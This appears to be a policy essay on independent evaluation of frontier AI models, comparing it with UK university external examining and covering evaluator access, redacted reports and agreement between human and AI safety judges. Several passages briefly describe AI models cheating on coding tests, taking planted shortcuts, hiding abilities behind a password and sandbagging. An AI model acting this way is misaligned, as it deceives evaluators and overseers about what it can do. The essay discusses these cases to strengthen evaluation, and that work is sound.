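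Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms as one way to prevent developers from shopping for favorable evaluators. Such terms would stop a developer from offering one evaluator worse access than another, but the developer could still hire the most lenient one. Developers would also have to register each evaluation before it began and publish every verdict, so that they could not discard unfavorable ones.

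The open letter's request for several evaluators would help more than it might seem if a model had to satisfy all of them. A developer that had to hire three of the five evaluators would pick those with thresholds of 50, 55 and 60. The strictest of the three would decide the result, so the threshold would return to 50. If only two of the three had to approve the model, the threshold would be 55.

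The most reliable remedy is for an independent body to assign evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, and this body could also match them with developers. Developers would lose some useful freedom, since they often know which evaluator has the right expertise or can keep their secrets safe. They could still object to a candidate for a stated reason, such as a competitor's investment in it, but not choose the replacement. Random assignment would achieve little in a field with only two or three qualified evaluators, so the body would do better to use all of them.

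## What evaluators may see, publish and change

An evaluator whom the developer neither chose nor pays may still miss a problem, or find one and be unable to act on it. The result depends on how far the evaluator can choose and see the evidence, publish the findings, and change the outcome. An evaluator may have much of one of these powers and none of another, so two models that both "passed independent evaluation" may have faced very different scrutiny.

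### An external examiner's powers

The department usually picks the sample of marked work that an external examiner reads, under the university's rules on size and range, and the examiner can normally ask for more. If five of 400 scripts were badly overmarked, a random sample of 40 would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a department that wanted to hide them could pick a sample that left them out. In a newer arrangement at Kingston University, described by QAA, the module leader, whose marking is under review, uses the university's software to confirm that the examiner has audited a sample and to upload the examiner's report.

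Examiners can be blunt in their annual reports, but the university largely controls who reads them. The University of Westminster's *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026) requires examiners to keep examination board proceedings and assessment processes confidential. Kingston University treats the report as public within the university and warns examiners that freedom of information law might require it to release a copy to others. City of Liverpool College's *HE External Expertise Policy* (2024) lets students read the full reports, except confidential reports to the head of the institution and reports that discuss individual students.

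Examiners have lost most of their power to alter results. Gill (2008), in *External examiners under pressure to uphold marks and avoid criticism*, quoted one who had objected to first-class marks for an answer that was "almost totally wrong". In three short meetings, staff made it clear to the examiner that the marks would stand. Another had worked for a university that let external examiners comment only on whether staff had followed procedures. Both were anonymous, and at least the first had written to Geoffrey Alderman, a prominent critic of the system, so their stories don't show how common such treatment was. But the Academy's 2015 survey suggests that the second examiner's experience was not unusual.

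A university can also cite one examiner's approval to answer other examiners' objections. At De Montfort University, four external examiners wrote to the vice-chancellor objecting to a 14% mark-up that had turned some fails into passes. According to Times Higher Education's *Mark-up of 14% gave 'fails' a pass*, the university had already stressed that the faculty's senior external examiner had approved the higher marks and that final degree results were unaffected.

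### How a "no" became a "yes" at Kingston

In 2004 an external examiner reviewed students' work at Kingston's School of Music. Her report form asked whether standards were comparable with those of similar programmes elsewhere in the UK, and she answered "no". The director of the school's MA course told colleagues by email that the report was "unfair and very damaging" and suggested asking her to amend it. The acting head of the school then contacted her, and she changed her answer to "yes". Her comments about over-generous marking stayed in the main text, according to *Kingston showed ‘lack of regard’ for external examiner’s role, says QAA* (Newman, 2009).

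The emails reached the press in June 2008. The examiner told the BBC that staff had warned her of "dire consequences for the music school", according to an apparent copy of the BBC's report posted online as *Bullies from Kingston University tried to bully an External Examiner* (2008). The university denied that anyone had pressured her, but QAA investigated and accepted that someone had. QAA also noted, in *Causes for Concern* (QAA, 2009), that this was one of the several hundred reports Kingston received each year, and that it had no evidence of a wider problem.

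The examiner had seen enough to reach a judgement and had written it down, but she lost control of what the public read. Universities at the time had to publish summaries of examiners' reports on a national website, and Kingston based its summary on the revised version. She had little power to change the outcome either. A second examiner had also criticised the marking, but the university's Board of Studies decided that it was "incorrect to criticise the standards of the degree on this basis".

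She changed her answer after a conversation about whether to compare Kingston with all universities or only with those that admitted similar students. The wording of the question made this easier, because "no" and "yes" could both have been honest answers, depending on the comparison. A developer could make an AI evaluator's answer just as easy to change by asking whether a model is as safe as "similar models" instead of whether it stays below a fixed threshold.

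QAA thought the duty to publish summaries had strongly influenced events, and that a repeat was "highly unlikely" because the duty had since ended. Its chief executive, Peter Williams, had opposed publishing full reports because examiners would be less candid. They were partly right, since nobody at Kingston would have worried about recruitment if applicants could not have seen the examiner's answer. But secrecy would have protected the school's reputation as much as the examiner's candour. A better remedy is to let the department correct only factual errors, and to publish any other change it requests.

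Official checks did not uncover the case. QAA's 2005 audit of Kingston found that external examining there worked effectively. After the leak, the university commissioned a review from the registrar of Goldsmiths, another London institution, who found Kingston's procedures "clear and robust". QAA placed only "limited reliance" on this conclusion because the reviewers had not spoken to any of the external examiners who raised concerns.

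### How Bournemouth reopened confirmed marks

At Bournemouth University in 2006, Paul Buckland, a professor of environmental archaeology, failed 14 of 16 resit papers. A second marker endorsed the marks and the board of examiners confirmed them. The leader of the archaeology programme then re-marked the papers without the authority of the board's chair. The chair, worried about appeals, had another member of staff mark them again. The final marks were close to Buckland's, but they moved some students from a clear fail to a marginal one, where their marks in other subjects might let them pass.

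An internal inquiry concluded that Buckland's marks should have been final once the board had accepted them. He felt the inquiry had not fully cleared his name, and he resigned and claimed constructive dismissal, meaning that his employer's conduct had entitled him to leave. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal found for him, holding that the university had fundamentally breached his contract and that the inquiry could not undo the breach. The judgment is reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Buckland v Bournemouth University Higher Education Corporation* (2010).

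The case concerned an internal marker, and the courts did not decide which marks the students deserved. An employment tribunal accepted that the programme leader had a legitimate concern about the second marking. But the case shows that a formally final result can change if someone inside the institution controls what happens next. Buckland could rely on an employment contract, but an outside evaluator would need its own agreement with the developer. That agreement could stop the developer from replacing an unwelcome result with one from a new test run unless the developer published both results and its reason for the second run.

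### Kinds of access and false passes

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, access to information about it, and enough time for testing. They divide access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Proposals to tie the depth of an audit to the evaluator's access are also based on their categories.

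| Access to the model | What evaluators can do | How a dangerous model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Safeguards hide what the model can do, and limits on use keep the test small |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The dangerous behaviour is rare or needs a prompt nobody tried |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | The model has a hidden ability that only further training would bring out |
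| White-box | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Evaluators lack the time, skill or background information to find the problem |

Rare behaviour is easy to miss with black-box access. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 1,000. An evaluator who runs 500 independent conversations has about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999<sup>500</sup>), and would need about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would do it about 1,000 times daily. Grey-box access helps if the danger lies in one short answer, because evaluators can calculate how likely the model is to give it. It helps less if the danger lies in a long series of actions, which may have many variations.

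Deeper access also helps evaluators find out why a model scored low. They can test a version that doesn't refuse requests, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it held back on purpose. With white-box access, they can train the model briefly on related tasks. If its score then jumps, the original score probably understated what it could do.

Evaluators with good access to the model may still lack information or time. If they don't know which safeguards the developer uses or what its own tests found, they may spend their time testing the wrong things. Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to repair a faulty test and run it again.

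Deeper access carries risks for developers too. An evaluator that works for several companies could pass one company's methods to another, and a dishonest one could misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms, as other industries do. This seems right for documents, but the risks are harder to manage for a model's internals, because the tools that would let outsiders study them without exposing secrets are still slow and awkward to use at scale.

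### METR inside Anthropic

METR had different kinds of access in two exercises in 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In the autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, mainly from records and interviews. It saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Records were probably more useful than model access for studying the speed of research.

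METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR chose its own methods, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split, but it disclosed the cancellation.

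Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

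These public figures are compatible with either a doubling or a much smaller acceleration. Most of the evidence that might have narrowed the range is secret, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another expert might have read it differently. AP (2026) reported in its summary of the story that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted METR's limit to well-specified tasks.

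METR's access was most valuable for checking Anthropic's public statements. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

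In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, but the measurements were too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers who saw only the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic believed.

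METR could see a great deal and publish its conclusions, but it could not make Anthropic change its verdict. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's review appeared. The public evidence does not show whether the review influenced that decision.

### Speaking to an evaluator

Evaluators rely partly on a developer's staff to tell them what to ask for. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

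The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

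The public evidence does not settle the dispute. A researcher whose job includes speaking to an evaluator could still disclose something that a legitimate policy protects, and a company could use such a policy to punish employees for being candid. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. Kingston's case became known four years after the event, through leaked emails and a whistleblower's disclosure.

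Developers could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance which staff may speak privately to evaluators and on which subjects. They could also promise not to punish anyone for answering honestly on those subjects, and name someone outside the employee's management to decide unclear cases.

### How often developers visibly respond

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often developers act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the researchers classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own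 safety frameworks.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

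The 86% is the share without a visible response, and the share that developers ignored may be far smaller. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or fixed it without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Evaluators also have some influence before publication. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. However, an announced fix counted as a response even if nobody had checked that it worked.

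Universities can reject an examiner's advice, but they generally have to answer it. City of Liverpool College, for instance, must formally consider each report, act where necessary and describe its responses in an annual monitoring report. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Developers could start by replying publicly to every significant finding within 30 days, with a planned fix or reasons for rejecting the finding. The evaluator would then test any fix.

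Letting evaluators block a release would work poorly under voluntary agreements, even though it would be more forceful. Developers would have more reason to admit only lenient evaluators, and one mistaken verdict could hold up a harmless model. A government or regulator is better placed to hold this power because it can also hear appeals.

### What a redacted report must still say

Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that giving evaluators deep access is the alternative to publishing it. Its case is unusually strong for research acceleration, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals speed up too, which is the hazard METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, made this argument after METR's report appeared and accepted that the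 redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so evaluators have to make difficult scientific judgements, which outsiders can check only if they see the evidence. Publication also lets competing developers copy methods that work, and makes it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that some redaction is unavoidable.

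Each argument is sound for a different kind of evidence. A method for faster training should stay secret, but a company's estimate of how much faster its research has become reveals little about how it achieved the speedup. But Anthropic alone decided which kind each piece of evidence was. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but it could not overrule a redaction. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

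A report can also withhold evidence without visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could read only in summary.

A redacted report should therefore still include the following.

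1. The evaluator's conclusion in its own words, with its uncertainty and any disagreement within the team.
2. The evidence the evaluator requested, and whether the developer supplied, refused or withdrew it.
3. A general description of each important redaction, the developer's reason for it, and whether the evaluator accepts that reason.
4. The conclusions that depend on secret evidence, and whether the public evidence alone would suggest a higher or lower risk.
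5. Any important evidence that the developer summarised or left out without marking a redaction.
6. Any difference between the developer's public and private accounts that could change a reader's view of the verdict.
7. Any changes to the evaluator's wording that the developer requested, apart from factual corrections, and whether the evaluator made them.
8. The developer's response to each finding, and a date for reconsidering the redactions.

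METR's November assessment already does much of this. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Stating whether the secret evidence raised or lowered METR's estimate would have made the assessment much more informative, with little downside. If that evidence had lowered the estimate towards two, readers would worry less about a tripling than if it had raised the estimate.

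Two developers must also disclose the same things for readers to compare them. If one publishes its estimate of research acceleration and the other only its use of computing power, readers cannot compare their verdicts, even if the same evaluator saw everything at both. Evaluators could agree on a short list of measures that no developer may redact, and give the figures as ranges where exact numbers would reveal too much.

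## Checking that different evaluators judge alike

Two evaluators with the same access, evidence and written threshold can still disagree about whether a model passes. When researchers asked university examiners to judge the same work separately, the examiners agreed much less than their confidence in the system would suggest.

### What happened when examiners read the same work

*External examiners' understanding and use of academic standards* (Bloxham and Price, 2014) describes an experiment with 24 experienced external examiners from 20 British universities, six each in chemistry, history, psychology and nursing. The six in each subject read the same five pieces of student work, all on the borderline between an upper and a lower second. Except in chemistry, they also had marking criteria. Nobody told them where the work came from or what mark it had received.

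The researchers showed each examiner three of the five pieces at a time and asked how two of them were alike but different from the third. This brought out the qualities that examiners noticed in real work, which may differ from those they think they should notice. The examiners then ranked the pieces on each quality and gave each piece an overall grade.

Only one of the 20 pieces had the same rank with all six examiners in its subject, and each of the others had at least three different ranks. Nine pieces were best or joint best for one examiner and worst or joint worst for another. If six people ranked five pieces at random, any one piece would have about a 52% chance of being put first by at least one person and last by another (1 − 2 × 0.8<sup>6</sup> + 0.6<sup>6</sup>), so chance alone would produce about ten such pieces in 20.

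The choice of borderline work explains some of this disagreement. Examiners who agreed on where the boundary lies could still put five nearly equal essays in different orders, so we can't infer from the experiment how often examiners would disagree about a clear first or a clear fail. Bloxham and Price also warn against drawing wider conclusions about consistency from so few people, who lacked the information about the course that a real examiner would have. They analysed only the order of the grades, so the results don't show how many marks apart the examiners were.

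The evidence on what examiners relied on is more useful, because a few people are enough to show that a problem can occur. *External Examiners' Standards Examined*, a conference paper by Price, Bloxham and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that each examiner named between three and ten qualities. Their lists overlapped most on surface features such as spelling and citation. When they used similar words for deeper qualities, they often ranked the pieces differently, apparently because they meant different things by those words. Most thought their standards came from official documents or from their own internal sense of quality. They rarely mentioned examples of student work, though Sadler thought a standard had to be fixed in such examples.

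### Calibration in Britain and Australia

Bloxham and Price recommended calibration, and the Academy's review did the same a year later. Advance HE's *The Degree Standards Project* describes a five-year programme that tried it in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Advance HE, the successor to the Higher Education Academy, ran a training course for external examiners and held calibration events in geography, music, law, chemistry and veterinary education.

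At a typical event, academics each marked the same pieces of work alone and shared their marks anonymously. They discussed each piece, first in small groups and then all together, until they agreed what standard it had reached. In another version, three or four academics marked work from other universities without knowing its original grade or which university had sent it.

Marks varied at every event, and Advance HE's *Calibration Standards* (2019) calls it "worrying" to think what the popular press would make of the range. The differences were not generally related to the markers' type of university. The organisers learned to focus on one standard at a time, ask for broad grades instead of percentages, and invite at least 12 people. They also kept judgements as anonymous as possible, since people who expect criticism may mark defensively.

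Some apparent disagreements about quality came from differences in universities' rules. One participant in the pilot course, commenting on an article on the higher education site Wonkhe, recalled an exercise in which people had to say whether they agreed that a piece of postgraduate work should fail. Several pointed out that it might fail at a university with a pass mark of 50% but pass at one where the mark was 40%.

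Advance HE reported that by 2019 more than 1,600 academics had taken the course, and 30 universities and colleges had adopted it to train their own staff. The totals later passed 2,400 examiners and reached 52 institutions. Advance HE also reported that 87% of the institutions involved had changed their external examining or intended to. These figures are for the course, and the calibration events were much smaller. The events' organisers thought it was too early to say whether marking had become more consistent outside the events or whether any improvement would last, and they published no measure of agreement before and after. Participation was voluntary for examiners and universities, and events depended on one committed person in each subject. When the public funding ended, Advance HE received a three-year licence to continue the course and the calibration work.

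There is better evidence from Australia. *Achievement Matters* (Hancock, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that calibrated accounting academics against five national standards for graduates, including knowledge, judgement and communication.

1. Reviewers received an assignment and three students' answers before the workshop. They judged online whether the assignment could reveal the standard at all and whether each answer met it, and gave their reasons.
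2. The organisers published these verdicts without names, so that reviewers could see how their own compared.
3. At the workshop, groups of four or five discussed the first answer until they agreed. The groups then argued out their remaining differences until the whole room agreed.
4. They did the same with the second and third answers.
5. They judged new answers to check that the agreement carried over.

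The project began in 2011 with 21 reviewers from 10 universities and grew to 35 from 17 institutions. It held eight workshops over three years, which practising accountants also attended. The organisers had hoped to settle two standards at the first workshop, but the reviewers disagreed so much that the group concentrated on written communication, which took three workshops. The reviewers agreed on accounting knowledge much faster.

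In one study within the project, the workshop halved the spread (standard deviation) of reviewers' marks, while a control group that did not attend showed no significant change. This is the strongest evidence in either country that calibration works. But reviewers marked the same students' work before and after the workshop, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers remembering what the group had decided about those answers.

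The improvement also faded. At first, reviewers marked new work at their own universities some weeks after a workshop. The team found evidence of "slippage" in their standards, so it moved the marking to the day after the workshop. Hancock and colleagues don't say how much of the gain had disappeared. Next-day marking suits a project that meets twice a year, but an AI evaluator may have to reach a verdict in any month.

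Watty, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Social moderation, assessment and assuring standards for accounting graduates*, found that 30 participants thought the process helped them to share an understanding of the standards and to design better assignments. This is weaker evidence than the change in marks, because people can feel calibrated when they are not. On assignment design, reviewers realised, for example, that a mark for a group project does not show how well any one student works in a team. They learned to decide whether an assignment could show what it was supposed to before reading any answers. AI evaluators could likewise ask whether a test could have revealed a danger before they argue about what the score means.

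### Why 84% agreement can mean very little

Organisers need a measure of agreement to know whether calibration has worked, but the obvious measure is misleading. Suppose two evaluators judge the same 100 cases and each passes 90.

| | Evaluator B passes | Evaluator B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Evaluator A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

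They agree on 84 cases. But two people who each passed 90% of cases at random would agree on 82% of them, both passing 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both failing 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) notes that 0.60 is a common minimum for strong agreement, though some textbooks set the minimum at 0.80. In that study, three AI models labelled treatment recommendations and often agreed on one category because the answers were lopsided. Their average kappa across categories was only 0.118.

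Kappa can fall very low when one verdict is rare. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives about 0.80 for the same 100 cases, compared with 0.11 for kappa. Someone promoting the evaluators could quote the higher figure and a critic the lower one. Publishing the whole table avoids that dispute. For safety, the most informative figures in it are probably the simplest: at least one evaluator failed 18 cases, and both failed only two of them.

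Evaluators can also report similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers as unsafe, but they often flagged different answers, and the kappa for each pair was between 0.47 and 0.66.

The direction of disagreements can also hint at their cause. In the example above they cancel out, with eight on each side. *MUSE* (2026) compared two OpenAI models as judges of 190 responses to attempts to draw out harmful help. The judges agreed on 83.7% of items, but the older judge found that the attacked model had fully complied in 12.1% of cases and the newer one in only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, it was the older judge that found it. A one-sided gap suggests that the judges draw the line in different places, which discussion might fix. When disagreements fall evenly on both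 sides, the judges are more likely to be careless or to be looking for different things.

### How well AI safety evaluators agree

The most worrying recent result is that human experts disagreed widely when rating the same chatbot responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and a calibrated rubric with eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the factor, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the least that researchers accept. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

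Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist consistently applied a different philosophy. One prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and another cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings hides a real dispute. With only three raters, they cannot show how common each philosophy is among psychiatrists, but they do show that a shared rubric may not resolve a disagreement about what a good answer is.

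Calibration does not always make evaluators agree closely enough. Outside safety, *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports that experts who rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution reached an agreement (kappa) of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

Evaluators agree much more when the question is concrete. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people judged chatbots' refusals. Their kappa was 0.85 or higher on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had refused, but only 0.20 and 0.29 on two qualities rated from 1 to 5. This exaggerates the contrast, because ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. *hacktrace* (2026) tested whether a person would agree with the labels on 305 coding runs, in some of which an AI model had cheated. The person agreed with the labels on whether the model had cheated in 97% of runs, but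 on the exact kind of cheating in only 78.5%. Five of the nine disagreements about whether it had cheated concerned edits to a test file, which the person did not count as cheating, and a short discussion could probably have settled all five.

AI graders disagree for similar reasons. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) gave the same responses to seven automated safety judges and found agreement (kappa) of about 0.23 across the group and between 0.03 and 0.67 for individual pairs. Some judges check whether the response complies with a harmful request, while others check it against a list of harmful categories, so they partly measure different things.

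Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a safety policy moved between 2.9% and 7.4% of items across the pass mark, depending on the judge. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed up to 10.5% of verdicts. A developer that rewrites its grading instructions between evaluating two models could therefore see a small improvement even if the second model is no safer.

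The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack on two older Anthropic models. A fixed set of rules judged the attack successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. ChatGPT judged it successful 64% of the time against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

All these studies measure agreement on single responses or runs. No public study appears to show how often two competing evaluation organisations would reach the same overall verdict on the same model from the same evidence. The government institutes' joint testing exercises come closest, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found none published after the one in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that people in that exercise could see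 the verdicts of two AI judges when checking them. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judges.

### A calibration round for AI evaluators

A calibration round could fill this gap. Most of its steps would come from the accounting project, with an added test of whether the effect lasts.

1. **Freeze one model.** A developer or government institute keeps one exact version available, with the same settings and safeguards, until the round ends. An older model would do, and developers would be more willing to share it.
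2. **Prepare a common file.** The organisers choose one hazard and one written threshold. They assemble about 60 cases, each with transcripts, test results and the test protocol, and remove the developer's name and verdict. Roughly half the cases should fall on each side of the threshold, with many close to it.
3. **Collect blind verdicts.** At least 12 evaluators from several organisations judge every case alone. They record a pass or a fail, their reasons, how confident they are, and which piece of evidence they trust least.
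4. **Discuss the differences.** Small groups work through the cases that divided them most, followed by the whole room. Evaluators may change their minds, but the organisers keep the original verdicts.
5. **Judge a second set.** Everyone judges new cases alone, including some from another developer's model. They judge a third set three months later. A control group judges all three sets without joining the discussion.
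6. **Publish the agreement.** The organisers publish a table of passes and fails for each pair of evaluators at each stage, and describe the disagreements that discussion did not resolve.

The mix of cases in step 2 makes the agreement figures easier to interpret. If each evaluator failed half the cases, 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68 instead of 0.11. Evaluators should not learn the exact proportion, or they may adjust their last few verdicts to match it.

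Blind verdicts matter because a developer's conclusion can influence anyone who reads it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers' account of assessing Google DeepMind's argument that a model was safe, suggests that reviewers judge the remaining risk for themselves before reading the developer's assessment. In a small field, the opinions of well-known colleagues can also influence evaluators.

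The common file tests only how evaluators read results. To find out whether they also run tests differently, two teams could each run the same 40 tasks on the frozen model, then grade both sets of transcripts without knowing which team produced them. The invented figures below show how many tasks each team judged the model to have completed.

| | Graded by team A | Graded by team B |
|---|---|---|
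| Tests run by team A | 12 | 13 |
| Tests run by team B | 22 | 23 |

If the threshold were 20 tasks, team A would pass the model on its own results and team B would fail it. The two teams grade almost identically, so nearly all the difference comes from how they ran the tests. They should compare their prompts, tools and hours of tuning, since discussing grading standards would achieve little. If the rows matched and the columns differed, the difference would come from grading, and the teams would need to calibrate their grading instead. Each team should run the tasks several times, because a model's results also vary by chance.

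Anthropic could have used the same method with the chemists who disagreed so widely about Mythos 5.1. If the chemists had also rated each other's transcripts, the company could have seen how much of the disagreement came from their different scenarios and how much from differences in the chemists' judgment.

Some transcripts, particularly those about weapons, would be too dangerous to circulate widely. Only evaluators with clearance could join those rounds, but the organisers could still publish the agreement figures. A greater difficulty is that evaluators compete for work and may not want the public to know how often they disagree. Advance HE suggested linking calibration to the accreditation of courses and the appointment of examiners. An AI accreditation body could go further and require evaluators to have taken part in a recent calibration round, which would avoid Britain's reliance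 on volunteers.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Evaluators could all learn the same mistake from calibration. If the most confident evaluator is too lenient, discussion may make the others lenient as well, and the agreement figures will improve. Collecting first verdicts anonymously reduces this pressure but can't remove it, because the discussion is supposed to change people's minds.

Automated judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether medical chatbots had shown appropriate uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who assessed the same 50 answers, and combining several judges did not make the verdicts more valid. The stricter clinician could also be wrong, so comparing the judges with human opinion does not establish who is right.

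The best check is to include cases whose answer the organisers know. They could train a model to hide an ability unless a prompt contains a password, then give evaluators transcripts from tests without the password. They could also plant a fault in the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses tasks with a deliberate shortcut that an AI agent can take instead of doing the work honestly. Two AI judges agreed on whether the agent had cheated in 87% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.96. A known shortcut gives evaluators something specific to look for, but someone must still confirm whether the agent took it.

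Suppose evaluators judge 20 cases that the organisers know to be dangerous. Before the discussion, the average evaluator wrongly passes four of them, and pairs of evaluators agree 75% of the time. On a matching set afterwards, pairs agree 95% of the time, but the average evaluator wrongly passes seven. If the organisers reported only agreement, the round would look like a success even though the evaluators made more errors. The organisers should therefore publish the error rate next to the agreement rate. They should also include cases they know to be harmless, because an evaluator who failed every case would make no errors on the dangerous ones.

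These checks need a fair number of cases from several developers. An evaluator who caught all 20 dangerous cases in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels and found that the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the responses. Many did little better than guessing on some models' responses. A judge that does well on one company's model may therefore be unreliable on a competitor's.

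Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and some questions have no known answer, such as whether a model could replace one of the world's leading weapons specialists, or how firmly a chatbot should direct a suicidal person to emergency help. If evaluators still disagree on such questions after seeing the same evidence and hearing each other's reasons, they should publish the disagreement and the reasons for it. If they disagree about values, as the psychiatrists did, whoever writes the standard has to choose between the competing values, because further calibration would only pressure the minority to give in.

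## Turning test results into a verdict

Evaluators who agree on every test result can still reach opposite verdicts, because they must also combine the results into one decision. Universities do this whenever a student graduates. Lecturers mark the student's work, the university combines those marks into a mark for each module, and a set of course-wide rules called a degree algorithm turns the module marks into a degree class.

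### How a degree algorithm works

Suppose a student averages 62 in year two and 71 in the final year, and needs 70 for a first. Nearly all universities leave out year one, so the student's class depends on the university's rule for counting the other two years.

| Rule | Final mark | Degree class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for both years | 66.5 | Upper second |
| 20% for year two, 80% for the final year | 69.2 | Upper second |
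| The same weights, with a borderline rule | 69.2 | Possibly a first |
| Final year alone | 71 | First |
| The better of equal weights and the final year alone | 71 | First |

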